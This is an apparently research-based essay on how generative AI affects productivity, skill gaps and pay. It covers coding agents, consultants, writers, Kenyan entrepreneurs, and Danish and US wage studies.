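Results from studies of earlier tools differed on whether junior or senior programmers gained more. aleximas summarises a 2024 study at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, where an AI coding tool increased junior staff's code output but had no significant effect for senior staff. At Google in the same year, AI features cut the time per task by 21 percent, and more experienced developers benefited more. *AI and jobs*, a wider review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed.

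Agents will probably help experienced developers more than beginners. Autocomplete supplies what beginners often lack, such as the right command or a standard solution. An agent can write the whole solution, leaving the developer to describe the task precisely and spot problems in the result. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), experienced developers using agents still cared a lot about correct and readable code. One said that most agents write messy, overlong code unless they are given enough instructions.

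Suppose a task takes a senior developer four hours and a junior eight. With an agent, the senior spends one hour instructing it and checking its work. The junior spends three hours and misses a fault, which takes a senior reviewer two hours to find and explain. A study that timed only the developers doing the task would conclude that juniors save more, five hours compared with three. Once the reviewer's time is counted, the team saves three hours in both cases, but the junior's task also uses two hours of a senior's more expensive time.

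Senior programmers may gain more from agents than juniors do, but this is still only a reasonable guess because the field data are inconclusive. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among less active developers, but these are not necessarily juniors, since senior people often spend their days on design and management. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that experienced Claude users succeed much more often than newcomers, but juniors can also acquire experience with the tool.

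Even if juniors gain more today, they may learn less. aleximas describes an experiment in which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill needed to check an agent's work. If fewer people acquire that skill, or employers hire fewer beginners, experienced developers will be harder to replace and could bargain for more of the gain.

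Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) warn that uneven uptake of AI could also widen gaps in skill and income. In *Who is using AI to code?*, they estimate that AI writes 29 percent of the functions (small, reusable blocks of code) in US projects written in Python.

### Why more code may be worth little

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes one organisation where AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, or 45 times the earlier rate. The person interviewed there had no way to convert those lines into money. Some of the extra code may be useless, and some may add to later maintenance.

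The METR trial from early 2025 shows that counting lines of code can suggest a large productivity gain even when AI slows developers down. The developers had defined their tasks before each was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so AI could not change the number of tasks. With AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they took longer to finish.

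Commits and pull requests have a similar weakness, because a developer or an agent can split one change into several. Completed tasks are closer to what an employer wants, but a repaired payment system and a new button colour can each count as one task. Asking developers how much they gained doesn't solve the problem either. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found that perceived gains were more positive than objectively measured ones.

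Employers can make things worse by rewarding AI use itself. According to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, Amazon dropped a leaderboard based on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Uber used up its AI budget in four months. AI sellers earn revenue from high use whether or not the code is good.

### From code written to software sold

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain remains at each step. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete and both types of agent, with output before AI set to 100.

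| Step | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,730 |
| Commits | 280 |
| Pull requests | 250 |
| Projects worked on | 150 |
| Releases | 130 |

The developer initially captures the gain from writing code with AI, as saved time or extra output, less what the employer pays for the tool. Colleagues then take on some of the work when they review the code. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code needed revision.

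Suppose a developer submits 10 pull requests a month, each needing two hours of review. With an AI agent, the developer submits 12.5, but each takes 2.4 hours to review because the code has more problems. Total review time grows from 20 hours to 30. If colleagues would otherwise have used those 10 hours to write one pull request of their own, the team gains 1.5 pull requests, while the developer gets credit for 2.5. The reviewers get no credit for the one they gave up. On an open-source project, they may be volunteers who do the extra reviewing in their free time.

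Reviewers also limit how much the firm can ship. Demirer and colleagues model each step as a combination of the previous step's output, X, and human effort, H. If both count equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), the formula is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When X and H both equal 1, Y is also 1. If AI then doubles X while human effort stays the same, Y rises by 21 percent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. With code that plentiful, 10 percent more effort from reviewers would raise output by 10 percent. A firm in this position should be willing to pay more for good reviewers, but it may overlook their value if it judges developers by the code they write.

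Once software is released, the gain still depends on whether anybody wants it. Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and at SourceForge, a site for downloading software. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of them fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data exclude software that firms build for internal use, which can save money without being sold. But someone who builds an app that nobody uses gains no revenue from coding faster, and the AI company has still been paid.

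## When does AI help weaker consultants and writers more than strong ones?

In most experiments, AI has narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers on tasks it does reliably, as it did in customer support. But people who use AI for consulting or writing have to judge its answers, because a report can be wrong and still read well, whereas faulty code often fails a test. Some people are much better at judging than others. In a trial with Kenyan business owners, who had to choose which of the AI's advice to follow, the weaker ones ended up worse off.

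### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It took place in 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available. Each consultant first completed a task without AI, which gave a measure of skill. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to continue without AI, use GPT-4, or use GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to use it well.

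About half of the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce useful answers to such tasks from simple prompts. The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands could grow most. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

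| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work about 32 percent higher in quality. Shoe-design experts who regraded the same answers found an even larger gain in quality.

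Consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved by about 43 percent with AI, compared with about 17 percent for those in the top half, according to Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. These figures probably overstate the difference, because they compare each AI user's score with the same person's earlier score, and some low scorers would have improved without AI, as among the support agents.

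The overall spread of quality scores was wider with AI. The standard deviation was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. Consultants who started out weaker moved closer to the others, but new differences appeared among AI users, perhaps because some used it better.

### The case GPT-4 got wrong

In the brand case, interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed. GPT-4 produced the wrong answer when given the instructions and all the materials. Consultants with AI were correct 19 percentage points less often than those without it.

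The trained group did worst, although the evidence that the two AI groups differed is weak. The training covered effective ways of using GPT-4 and may have made people trust it more. OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) recommends that workers also learn to assess AI critically.

Graders who did not know the correct answer found the AI users' advice more persuasive, even when it was wrong. If a real client followed the wrong advice, the consulting firm would still have saved 7 to 12 minutes of work, but the client would bear most of the harm.

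Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested only one case that GPT-4 would handle poorly, and they chose it for that reason, so we cannot tell from the result how often consultants meet such cases. The experiment shows that AI can make skilled people less accurate. But its main results do not compare the losses of weaker and stronger consultants, so they do not show that AI widens the gap between them.

### Writers with ChatGPT

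Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found a clearer narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger writers. Their study was an online experiment, not a workplace deployment, with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each completed two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as writing a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, which they could use for the second task.

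Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for quality. Professionals from the same occupations graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. Under one pay scheme, each point was worth $1. Another added $3 for a grade of 6 or 7 and produced almost the same results.

People without ChatGPT took 27 minutes to finish the second task. Those with access to it finished about 11 minutes sooner, a 40 percent reduction, and the quality of their work rose by 18 percent. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT but only 0.14 with it, so earlier performance was a much weaker predictor of the second grade.

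People with low first grades gained 1 to 2 points, while people with high first grades kept their grades, so the gap in quality narrowed. Both groups saved about 10 minutes.

Most participants earned the same however long they took, so they could keep all the time they saved. The extra quality was worth much less to them, since the average grade was 0.73 points higher with ChatGPT, which paid 73 cents under the simpler scheme. An employee on an hourly wage or a salary would not automatically get to keep the saved time.

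Most of the narrowing probably came from people submitting ChatGPT's work as their own. A third of the group with access said they submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53 percent said they edited it, but most of them spent no more than two minutes doing so. Those who edited for longer did not get better grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this use of ChatGPT "passive pasting" and consider it closer to automation than to learning.

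ChatGPT suited these tasks unusually well because they didn't require knowledge of a particular company or precise facts. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their jobs, mostly because it lacked this kind of knowledge.

### Kenyan business owners who needed to choose

The Kenyan trial tested AI on decisions with real money at stake. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 owners of small businesses such as restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. Their monthly profits mostly ranged from about $15 to $340. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the other half received a standard business guide. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the average owner received nearly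 two dozen suggestions in total.

On average, the AI assistant had no detectable effect on an index of revenue and profit over the next two months. But owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial did about 8 percent worse with the assistant, while those above the median did about 15 percent better. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version that *Management Science* accepted, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent for the lower group.

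The February 2024 draft by Otis and colleagues has stronger evidence of a loss for the weaker half than of a gain for the stronger half. The weaker half lost 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.15. The stronger half gained 0.19, but the interval ran from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.38.

Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, these moves often raised costs or reduced margins without attracting enough new business. Customers gained from the price cuts, but the trial tracked only the owners' revenue and profit. Stronger owners found advice that suited their situation. One found an alternative power source for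 blackouts, and another introduced a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

This explanation is less certain than the result. The researchers reached the explanation by exploring the chat logs and surveys, and their February 2024 draft concluded instead that weaker owners asked for help with harder problems.

### Can AI close gaps between education groups?

BCG hires only about 1 percent of its applicants, and Noy and Zhang recruited only college-educated people, so neither experiment could show whether AI narrows the larger skill differences across the whole population.

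Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, tested 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to use AI. The participants improved a badly written email, judged two arguments about universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult text. On a five-point scale, access to ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.8 points for the email, 0.4 for the judgement and 1.4 for the questions. GPT-4 graded the work, and the researchers checked samples of its grades.

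Graduates and non-graduates gained about equally from AI, as did professionals and people in other occupations. Age made more difference. Without AI, people aged 35 or under had little or no lead over those above 50, but with AI they led by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

Haslberger and colleagues measured the spread of grades as a percentage of the average grade. This percentage fell slightly for the email and the comprehension questions, but rose from 36 to 42 percent for the judgement task. The two falls occurred only because average grades rose, as the spread in points grew on all three tasks.

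In an experiment in Argentina in late 2025, Cruces and colleagues found that AI closed most of the performance gap between more and less educated people. They gave 1,174 adults an email from a fictional boss and several sources of information, and asked for a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a college or other postsecondary course scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less education. With AI, they scored 0.139 higher. AI raised scores by 0.834 standard deviations for the more educated group and 1.242 for the less educated group.

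Right after the task, participants answered questions about the business problem without using AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant during the task scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they kept part of the gain. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than more educated participants who had also used it.

Cruces and colleagues say one reason their result differs from the British one is that education made little difference to performance without AI in Britain, so there was hardly a gap to close. This explains only part of the difference, because graduates there scored significantly higher on the comprehension questions and ChatGPT did not clearly reduce that lead. The newer model may also have helped less educated people more, but no experiment has compared the two models on the same task.

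### When do gaps narrow or widen?

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, propose that AI's effect on the gap between weaker and stronger users depends on the judgement burden, their term for the expertise and effort needed to tell usable AI output from unusable output. In their account, the gap narrows when AI supplies expertise that weaker users lack and its output is reliable, or when someone else has already checked the output. The gap widens when users must check it themselves, because weaker users are less able to do so.

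Suppose a weaker worker scores 40 on a task alone and a stronger one scores 70, a gap of 30 points. A good AI answer scores 75 and a bad one scores b. The weaker worker submits whatever the AI produces. The stronger worker spots every bad answer and does the task without AI instead. If p is the share of AI answers that are good, the average gap becomes

gap = (1 − p) × (70 − b)

If a bad answer scores 30 and half the answers are good, the gap between the stronger and weaker worker falls from 30 points to 20. It widens only when fewer than 25 percent of the answers are good. But if a bad answer scores 0, the gap widens when fewer than 57 percent are good. The same AI can therefore narrow gaps in writing, where a poor draft does little harm, and widen them in business decisions, where a mistaken price cut can cost a month's profit. If the stronger worker also fails to notice bad answers, the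 gap disappears and both can do worse than without AI.

The table compares this explanation with the evidence.

| Study | What users had to do with the AI's output | Result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Use replies based on the best agents' chats | Weaker agents gained more | Yes |
| Noy and Zhang | Submit general writing | Weaker writers' grades rose more | Yes |
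| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, shoe project | Use ideas and text that GPT-4 produced well | Weaker consultants improved more | Yes, but without a control group |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, brand case | Notice that GPT-4 had missed a clue | AI users were less accurate on average | Unclear, because there is no split by skill |
| Otis and colleagues | Choose among many suggestions | Weaker owners lost, stronger ones may have gained | Yes |
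| Haslberger and colleagues | Use help with three text tasks | Similar gains by education, larger gains for the young | Only in part |
| Cruces and colleagues | Solve a problem with all the facts provided | Less educated people gained more | Yes |

The British judgement task does fit, because it had no correct answer, ChatGPT helped least with it, and the relative spread of grades grew. The age gap doesn't fit, because younger and older people performed about equally without AI, so they differed little in the expertise the tasks required. Younger people were probably better at using ChatGPT, which is a separate skill. More educated Argentines also wrote more detailed prompts and used the assistant somewhat more effectively, but this advantage was too small to offset the help that less educated people received.

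The evidence from programming is mixed. According to Cruces and colleagues, a study of more than 160,000 developers found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones, although the company trials of GitHub Copilot suggested larger gains for less experienced developers. A weakness of the judgement explanation is that someone who already knows the result can usually find a reason to call the judgement burden heavy or light. For example, one could argue that checking code requires more judgement outside such trials. Dang and Nguyen also knew the results when they sorted the earlier studies.

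In their own study, students in one half of an economics course received AI-generated podcasts and study guides that a teaching assistant had checked. This was associated with a gain of 2.34 marks out of 50, about three-quarters of which came from the bottom fifth of marks. But no students received the same materials unchecked, so the study does not show whether the checking mattered. Any extra study material might have had this effect. A better test would randomly give some workers AI advice that an expert had checked and others the same advice unchecked.

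If the explanation is right, employers can help weaker workers by paying an expert to check AI output before the workers use it. But these experts, like code reviewers, may get little credit. Dang and Nguyen note that universities often leave this kind of work out of their workload records.

### Why narrower performance may not narrow pay

In their experiment, Cruces and colleagues paid participants according to their rank among people with the same level of education and the same access to AI. The top third of each group received about $18 in supermarket vouchers, the middle third half as much, and the bottom third nothing. The average payment was therefore the same in every group, with or without AI, even though AI closed three-quarters of the performance gap. The researchers chose this scheme for simplicity and fairness, but an employer that divides a fixed bonus pool by rank would produce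 a similar result.

BCG also rewarded rank in its experiment. Consultants who made an honest effort, except the bottom 5 percent, received recognition that counted towards their annual bonus. The company told supervisors who was in the top 20 percent, which could help those consultants' bonuses and promotion prospects. The number of people in the top 20 percent stays the same however much AI improves everyone's work.

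Suppose AI raises a weaker consultant's score from 40 to 57 and a stronger one's from 60 to 70. If the firm pays in proportion to scores, the stronger consultant's lead in pay falls from 50 to 23 percent. If it promotes whoever scores higher, the stronger consultant still gets the promotion. The firm might also decide that 57 is good enough and stop paying extra for the stronger consultant. Pay would then become more equal, but the weaker consultant's pay wouldn't rise and the firm would keep the savings.

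People in different jobs also do different tasks. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the experiments give everyone the same tasks, so they provide little evidence about inequality between occupations or between junior and senior staff. For example, a junior consultant who can now draft a better press release still doesn't do the same work as a partner.

Noy and Zhang warn that wages could fall even as productivity rises if AI lets many more people do the work. Zhang told MIT News that the right policy depends on whether AI raises pay for lower-paid workers or mainly for people who already earn a lot.

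### What changes with stronger models?

The experiments used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that a new model may bring any task within AI's ability. A current model would probably find the clue in BCG's interview notes, so the 19-point loss is a poor guide to how consultants would do on that case today. In the example above, a more reliable AI also narrows the gap between the two workers.

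Better models may not make AI's answers more reliable in practice, because people will also give them harder tasks. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch. Dang and Nguyen cite research showing that people become more complacent about a decision aid as it appears more reliable. If mistakes do become harder to catch, stronger workers could lose their advantage in spotting them, and clients or customers would suffer more of the harm.

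A more capable model still needs the right facts. It cannot account for the detergent a car wash's customers keep asking for unless the owner mentions it or gives it access to the records. Owners who know their business well may therefore keep an advantage even when the AI reasons better than they do.

AI may eventually do this work without help from weaker or stronger workers. Even with GPT-3.5, the people in Noy and Zhang's experiment did not measurably improve the quality of ChatGPT's writing. If an employer can get the same text without a writer, the gap between weak and strong writers no longer matters much, and neither group has much bargaining power to claim a share of the gain.

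## Do workers who use AI earn more?

People who use AI at work earn more than people in the same occupation who don't, but they already earned more before ChatGPT came out. The best evidence on what happened afterwards comes from Denmark, where researchers matched people's answers about AI to their pay records. By the end of 2024, using AI had not raised average pay there by enough to detect. A US study reports that pay has fallen behind in the occupations where workers use AI most, but its evidence is much weaker.

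### Two years of Danish pay records

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) covers 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time: teachers, journalists, legal staff, programmers, accountants, office clerks, financial advisers, and workers in marketing, human resources, customer support and IT support. In late 2024, the researchers invited 115,000 people to take a survey, and about 25,000 from 7,000 workplaces completed it. About 60 percent of respondents had used a chatbot for work. The researchers linked the answers to monthly tax records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

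Only about one in five of those invited finished the survey, so respondents might have been unusually keen on AI. To test for this, the researchers randomly varied the prize for taking part. Larger prizes drew more people, but the additional respondents used AI about as much as the others.

AI users whose employers encouraged them to use it earned about 9 percent more than similar people in the same occupation who had neither used it nor been encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4 percent more than that same group. These gaps existed before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have caused them. Economists have mistaken such pay gaps for effects of technology before. Alan Krueger found in the early 1990s that people who used computers at work earned more, but John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later found a similar premium for people who used pencils.

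Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare how pay changed for users and non-users after November 2022. They found no difference in the growth of earnings, hourly pay or hours, and ruled out an average effect on earnings larger than 2 percent. They also found no gain among daily users, people who had started by late 2023, or people whose employers encouraged use and provided training and a company chatbot. They found no significant effect in any single occupation, although these estimates are much less precise.

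Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' pay before ChatGPT, and the main estimates account for this. The researchers also found no effect when they compared workers only by whether their employer encouraged AI use, which workers control less than their own use of AI.

Total wages did not rise at Danish workplaces that encouraged AI, and non-users there did no better than non-users elsewhere, so these employers do not seem to have shared the gain with all their staff either. In contrast, some research finds higher wages at European firms that adopt AI.

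### Where the 3 to 7 percent figure comes from

An earlier version of Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reported that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. They calculated this figure from two sets of survey answers, not from pay records.

In one set of questions, users reported how often they used AI and roughly how many minutes it saved on a day when they used it. Someone who used it once a week and saved between 15 and 60 minutes was counted as saving 37.5 minutes, or 1.6 percent of a 40-hour week. The average saving was 2.8 percent of working hours in the 2025 version and 3.0 percent in the 2026 revision, where it ranged from 0.7 percent for teachers to 6.1 percent for marketing professionals.

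These savings are much smaller than the gains in most experiments, partly because the typical user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day. Researchers also tend to choose experimental tasks that suit AI.

The researchers also asked workers, "Have AI chatbots affected your labor earnings?" and, if so, by how much. About 97 percent of users said their earnings had not changed. The researchers then fitted a straight line relating users' reported changes in earnings to the share of time they reported saving. Its slope was 0.03 to 0.07, with the higher figure for workplaces that encouraged AI. This means that users who saved 10 percent of their hours would, on average, report a change in earnings 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher than users who saved no time.

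Workers may not know how AI has affected their pay. Someone who gets a 3.5 percent raise cannot know that it would have been 3 percent without AI. Random errors in workers' estimates of time saved would also make pass-through look too low, but enthusiasts might exaggerate both the time saved and the effect on their pay, which would make it look too high. Humlum and Vestergaard warned that a pass-through of this size would not be detectable in the actual pay records, and advised caution about the exact rate.

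The March 2026 revision no longer reports the 3 to 7 percent figure. It still uses the survey question about earnings, and 97.7 percent of users and 99.5 percent of non-users said AI had made no difference to their earnings.

### How large a raise could the study have missed?

Suppose a worker earns $5,000 a month and AI makes them 3 percent more productive, which is worth $150 a month to the employer. The Danish results rule out an average raise of 3 percent, which would give the worker the full $150, but not a raise of 1.5 percent, which would give them $75, or half of the gain.

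| Share of a 3 percent gain that reaches pay | Raise | Consistent with the 2 percent limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (about the middle of the Danish survey estimate) | 0.15 percent | Yes |
| 26 percent | 0.8 percent | Yes |
| 50 percent | 1.5 percent | Yes |
| 67 percent | 2 percent | Only just |
| 100 percent | 3 percent | No |

The 26 percent comes from Swedish research on how pay changes when one worker becomes more productive. When a whole firm becomes more productive, pass-through is 10 percent in the same research and ranges from 5 to 15 percent in other estimates that Humlum and Vestergaard cite. Employers could therefore be sharing AI's gains as much as they usually share other gains, and the Danish study would still find no effect on pay.

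The 2025 version used pay records up to June 2024 and had a tighter limit of 1 percent. With a gain of 2.8 percent, that limit would have ruled out any pass-through above about 36 percent. The revision covers six more months, but its higher limit allows for a larger raise.

People who reported saving more than an hour on each day they used AI had no detectable increase in earnings either, which is a stronger reason to doubt that half of the gain reached workers. An hour is an eighth of an eight-hour day, so if workers received half of the gain, someone who used AI every day would get a raise of about 6 percent. However, this argument depends on people judging their savings correctly, which the programmers in METR's first trial did not.

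If the true time savings were only 1 percent, the study could not detect the resulting rise in pay even if workers received the entire gain. The result is therefore better evidence of how much pay rose than of the share of the gain that workers received.

### Users who changed occupation

AI users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation. By December 2024, they had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4 percent of a full-time job, relative to non-users. The link was strongest in IT support, and there were signs of it among office clerks. The researchers think newcomers to these jobs can often choose their own tools and don't need a formal qualification. They found no link among teachers or accountants, who need years of training.

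Between November 2022 and December 2024, the earnings of AI users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points more than those of other Danish workers. About 3 of the 12 points came from moving into occupations that generally pay more.

The 12 points do not isolate the effect of AI, because Humlum and Vestergaard compared these users with all Danes who had a job in both months, most of whom had not changed occupation. People often change occupation because the new job pays better, with or without AI. A fairer comparison would be with non-users who also changed occupation.

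AI may have helped some people get or keep a better job, for example by explaining things that an experienced colleague would already know. But others may have started using AI because they were new to a job and needed help. The survey covers only people who were working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it would miss a journalist who lost their job and left the profession.

Even if AI had caused all the extra moves and the full 12 points, average earnings among users would have risen by only about 0.5 percent (4 percent of 12), well within the study's 2 percent limit.

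### Would the comparison miss a change that affects everyone?

Like other difference-in-differences comparisons, the Danish study would not detect a change in pay that affected users and non-users alike, such as a fall in wages for all office clerks. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think that any such effect was small. The 11 occupations together accounted for about 20 percent of all Danish hours and earnings both before and after ChatGPT. Almost no non-users thought AI had affected their pay. They also built a model of the labour market in which AI can affect non-users only through its effects on users and on firms that encourage its use. Since outcomes for both had changed little, the model implies that non-users' pay had hardly changed either.

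The stable 20 percent share is good evidence against a large change in pay, but not against a small one. If pay in these occupations fell by 2 percent while hours stayed the same, their share of earnings would fall only from 20 to about 19.7 percent. A fall in pay in one occupation could also cancel out a rise in another.

The model is less convincing for the AI of late 2026. In it, chatbots produce something only when a worker uses them, which leaves out agents that work largely on their own. Employers may also hold back on hiring or raises, whether or not they have adopted AI, because they expect it to do more later. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison would miss this effect.

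### The Apollo study

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared whole occupations, so they could in principle detect a change that affects AI users and non-users alike. Both work at Apollo Global Management, an investment firm. They measured AI use with the Anthropic Economic Index, which scores an occupation by the share of its tasks that people do with Claude, weighting important tasks more heavily. They called an occupation highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5. About 5.8 million Americans, or 3.7 percent of the workforce, work in these occupations.

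The study covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. From 2023, real wages (pay adjusted for inflation) in highly exposed occupations were 6.7 percent lower than their earlier relationship to other occupations would predict. Edlich and Slok describe this as slower wage growth, but their method estimates a single difference in the level of pay for the whole period from 2023, not a 6.7 percent loss every year. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 per worker.

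Lower-paid occupations lost the most, with an estimated loss of 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and no significant loss in the highest-paid quarter. The estimated loss was 24.3 percent for service occupations, but the researchers urge caution because the sample was small.

Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on employment overall. They suggest that firms are capturing AI's productivity gains by holding down wages instead of cutting jobs.

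The study does not measure productivity or profit, so its data cannot show whether firms gained anything. Even if AI did lower wages, competition could have forced firms to pass the savings on to customers. The study estimates that employment fell by about 6 percent, but this estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 percent interval runs from a 21 percent fall to an 11 percent rise, so firms could have cut a fifth of these jobs without the study detecting it.

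It is also unclear what the 6.7 percent compares. The paper's text describes a comparison between occupations with exposure scores above and below 0.5, but its formula uses the score itself. The paper also gives an estimate for blue-collar occupations, few of which are likely to score above 0.5. If the researchers used the score itself, 6.7 percent is the difference between an occupation whose workers do none of their tasks with Claude and one whose workers do all of them. No occupation scores above 0.745, and the average is 0.171, so an occupation scoring 0.6 would have lost about 3 percent relative to the average one.

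### What critics say about it

Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports that only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed. With so few, changes unrelated to AI in two or three of them could produce much of the result.

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared, which could have influenced Edlich and Slok's results. They acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected their estimates.

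The wage data are also poorly suited to tracking changes from year to year. Each year's figures combine three years of answers to a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, so most of the answers behind the 2023 figures date from before ChatGPT. A sudden change in pay should therefore show up only gradually, and changes in how the agency classifies jobs can look like changes in pay.

凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, includes a response from Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank that focuses on workers. He thinks AI could well push down pay in some jobs but considers the Apollo sample too small to be convincing. He also points out that programmers may have fallen behind partly because pay rose in the comparison group. If AI makes software cheaper, companies can spend the savings on other things and raise demand for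 other workers.

Zipperer puts more weight on employers' power than on technology. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, published by the Economic Policy Institute two years before the Apollo study, Josh Bivens and Zipperer blamed weak wage growth on policy decisions that had strengthened employers against workers, and wrote that "technological advances, like AI, have little to do with this". If they are right, the same AI tool could raise pay where workers have strong bargaining power and lower it where they don't.

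Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, doubts the Apollo result. He sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed pay in any industry or group, according to 凤凰网科技. But he expects that AI may eventually affect wages more than employment in the United States, where people change jobs often and the social safety net is fairly weak.

His MIT colleague David Autor has a more basic objection. Knowing that AI can do some of an occupation's tasks does not tell us whether its pay will rise or fall. Autor and Neil Thompson compared two occupations that computers changed over the past 40 years:

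| Occupation | Change in employment | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | −32% | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |

Computers took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work, so the remaining jobs needed more expertise and paid better. Inventory work became easier to learn, which let more people do it and lowered the pay. An average across all exposed occupations can hide both changes, and it can be negative simply because a study includes more occupations like inventory work.

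The same month the study came out, Slok (2026) also expressed doubts about exposure measures, writing in *AI Exposure* that there is no consensus about what exposure to AI means.

The Danish and American results could both be right if AI had lowered pay equally for users and non-users in exposed occupations. But exposed occupations in Denmark did not lose a noticeable share of national earnings, and a Finnish study that Humlum and Vestergaard cite found no unusual change in hours or earnings in exposed occupations. The Danish study also follows the same people over time, whereas the Apollo study uses average pay for an occupation, which can change just because different people work in it. The Danish results are more reliable, but they end in 2024 and cannot rule out a fall in American pay in 2025.

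### What German tax advisers planned to pay

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked employers what they expected to do with the gains from automation. They surveyed German tax advisers, most of whom run small firms, between November 2024 and April 2025. The final sample had 1,736 responses, and the median firm had nine employees.

The advisers first estimated how much of the work in four tax occupations computers could already do. Three quarters of them, chosen at random, then saw higher estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute puts the share at 100 percent for tax clerks, 80 percent for certified tax assistants, 62 percent for tax advisers and 57 percent for auditors. Nearly all the advisers had guessed too low for clerks. Those who saw all four figures raised their own estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

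The researchers then estimated how this change in beliefs affected the advisers' expectations for their firms.

| Expected change in | Without the new information | Effect of the change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +12.2% | +1.6 percentage points |
| Profit | +10.4% | +2.6 percentage points |
| Wages | +6.3% | +0.3 percentage points |

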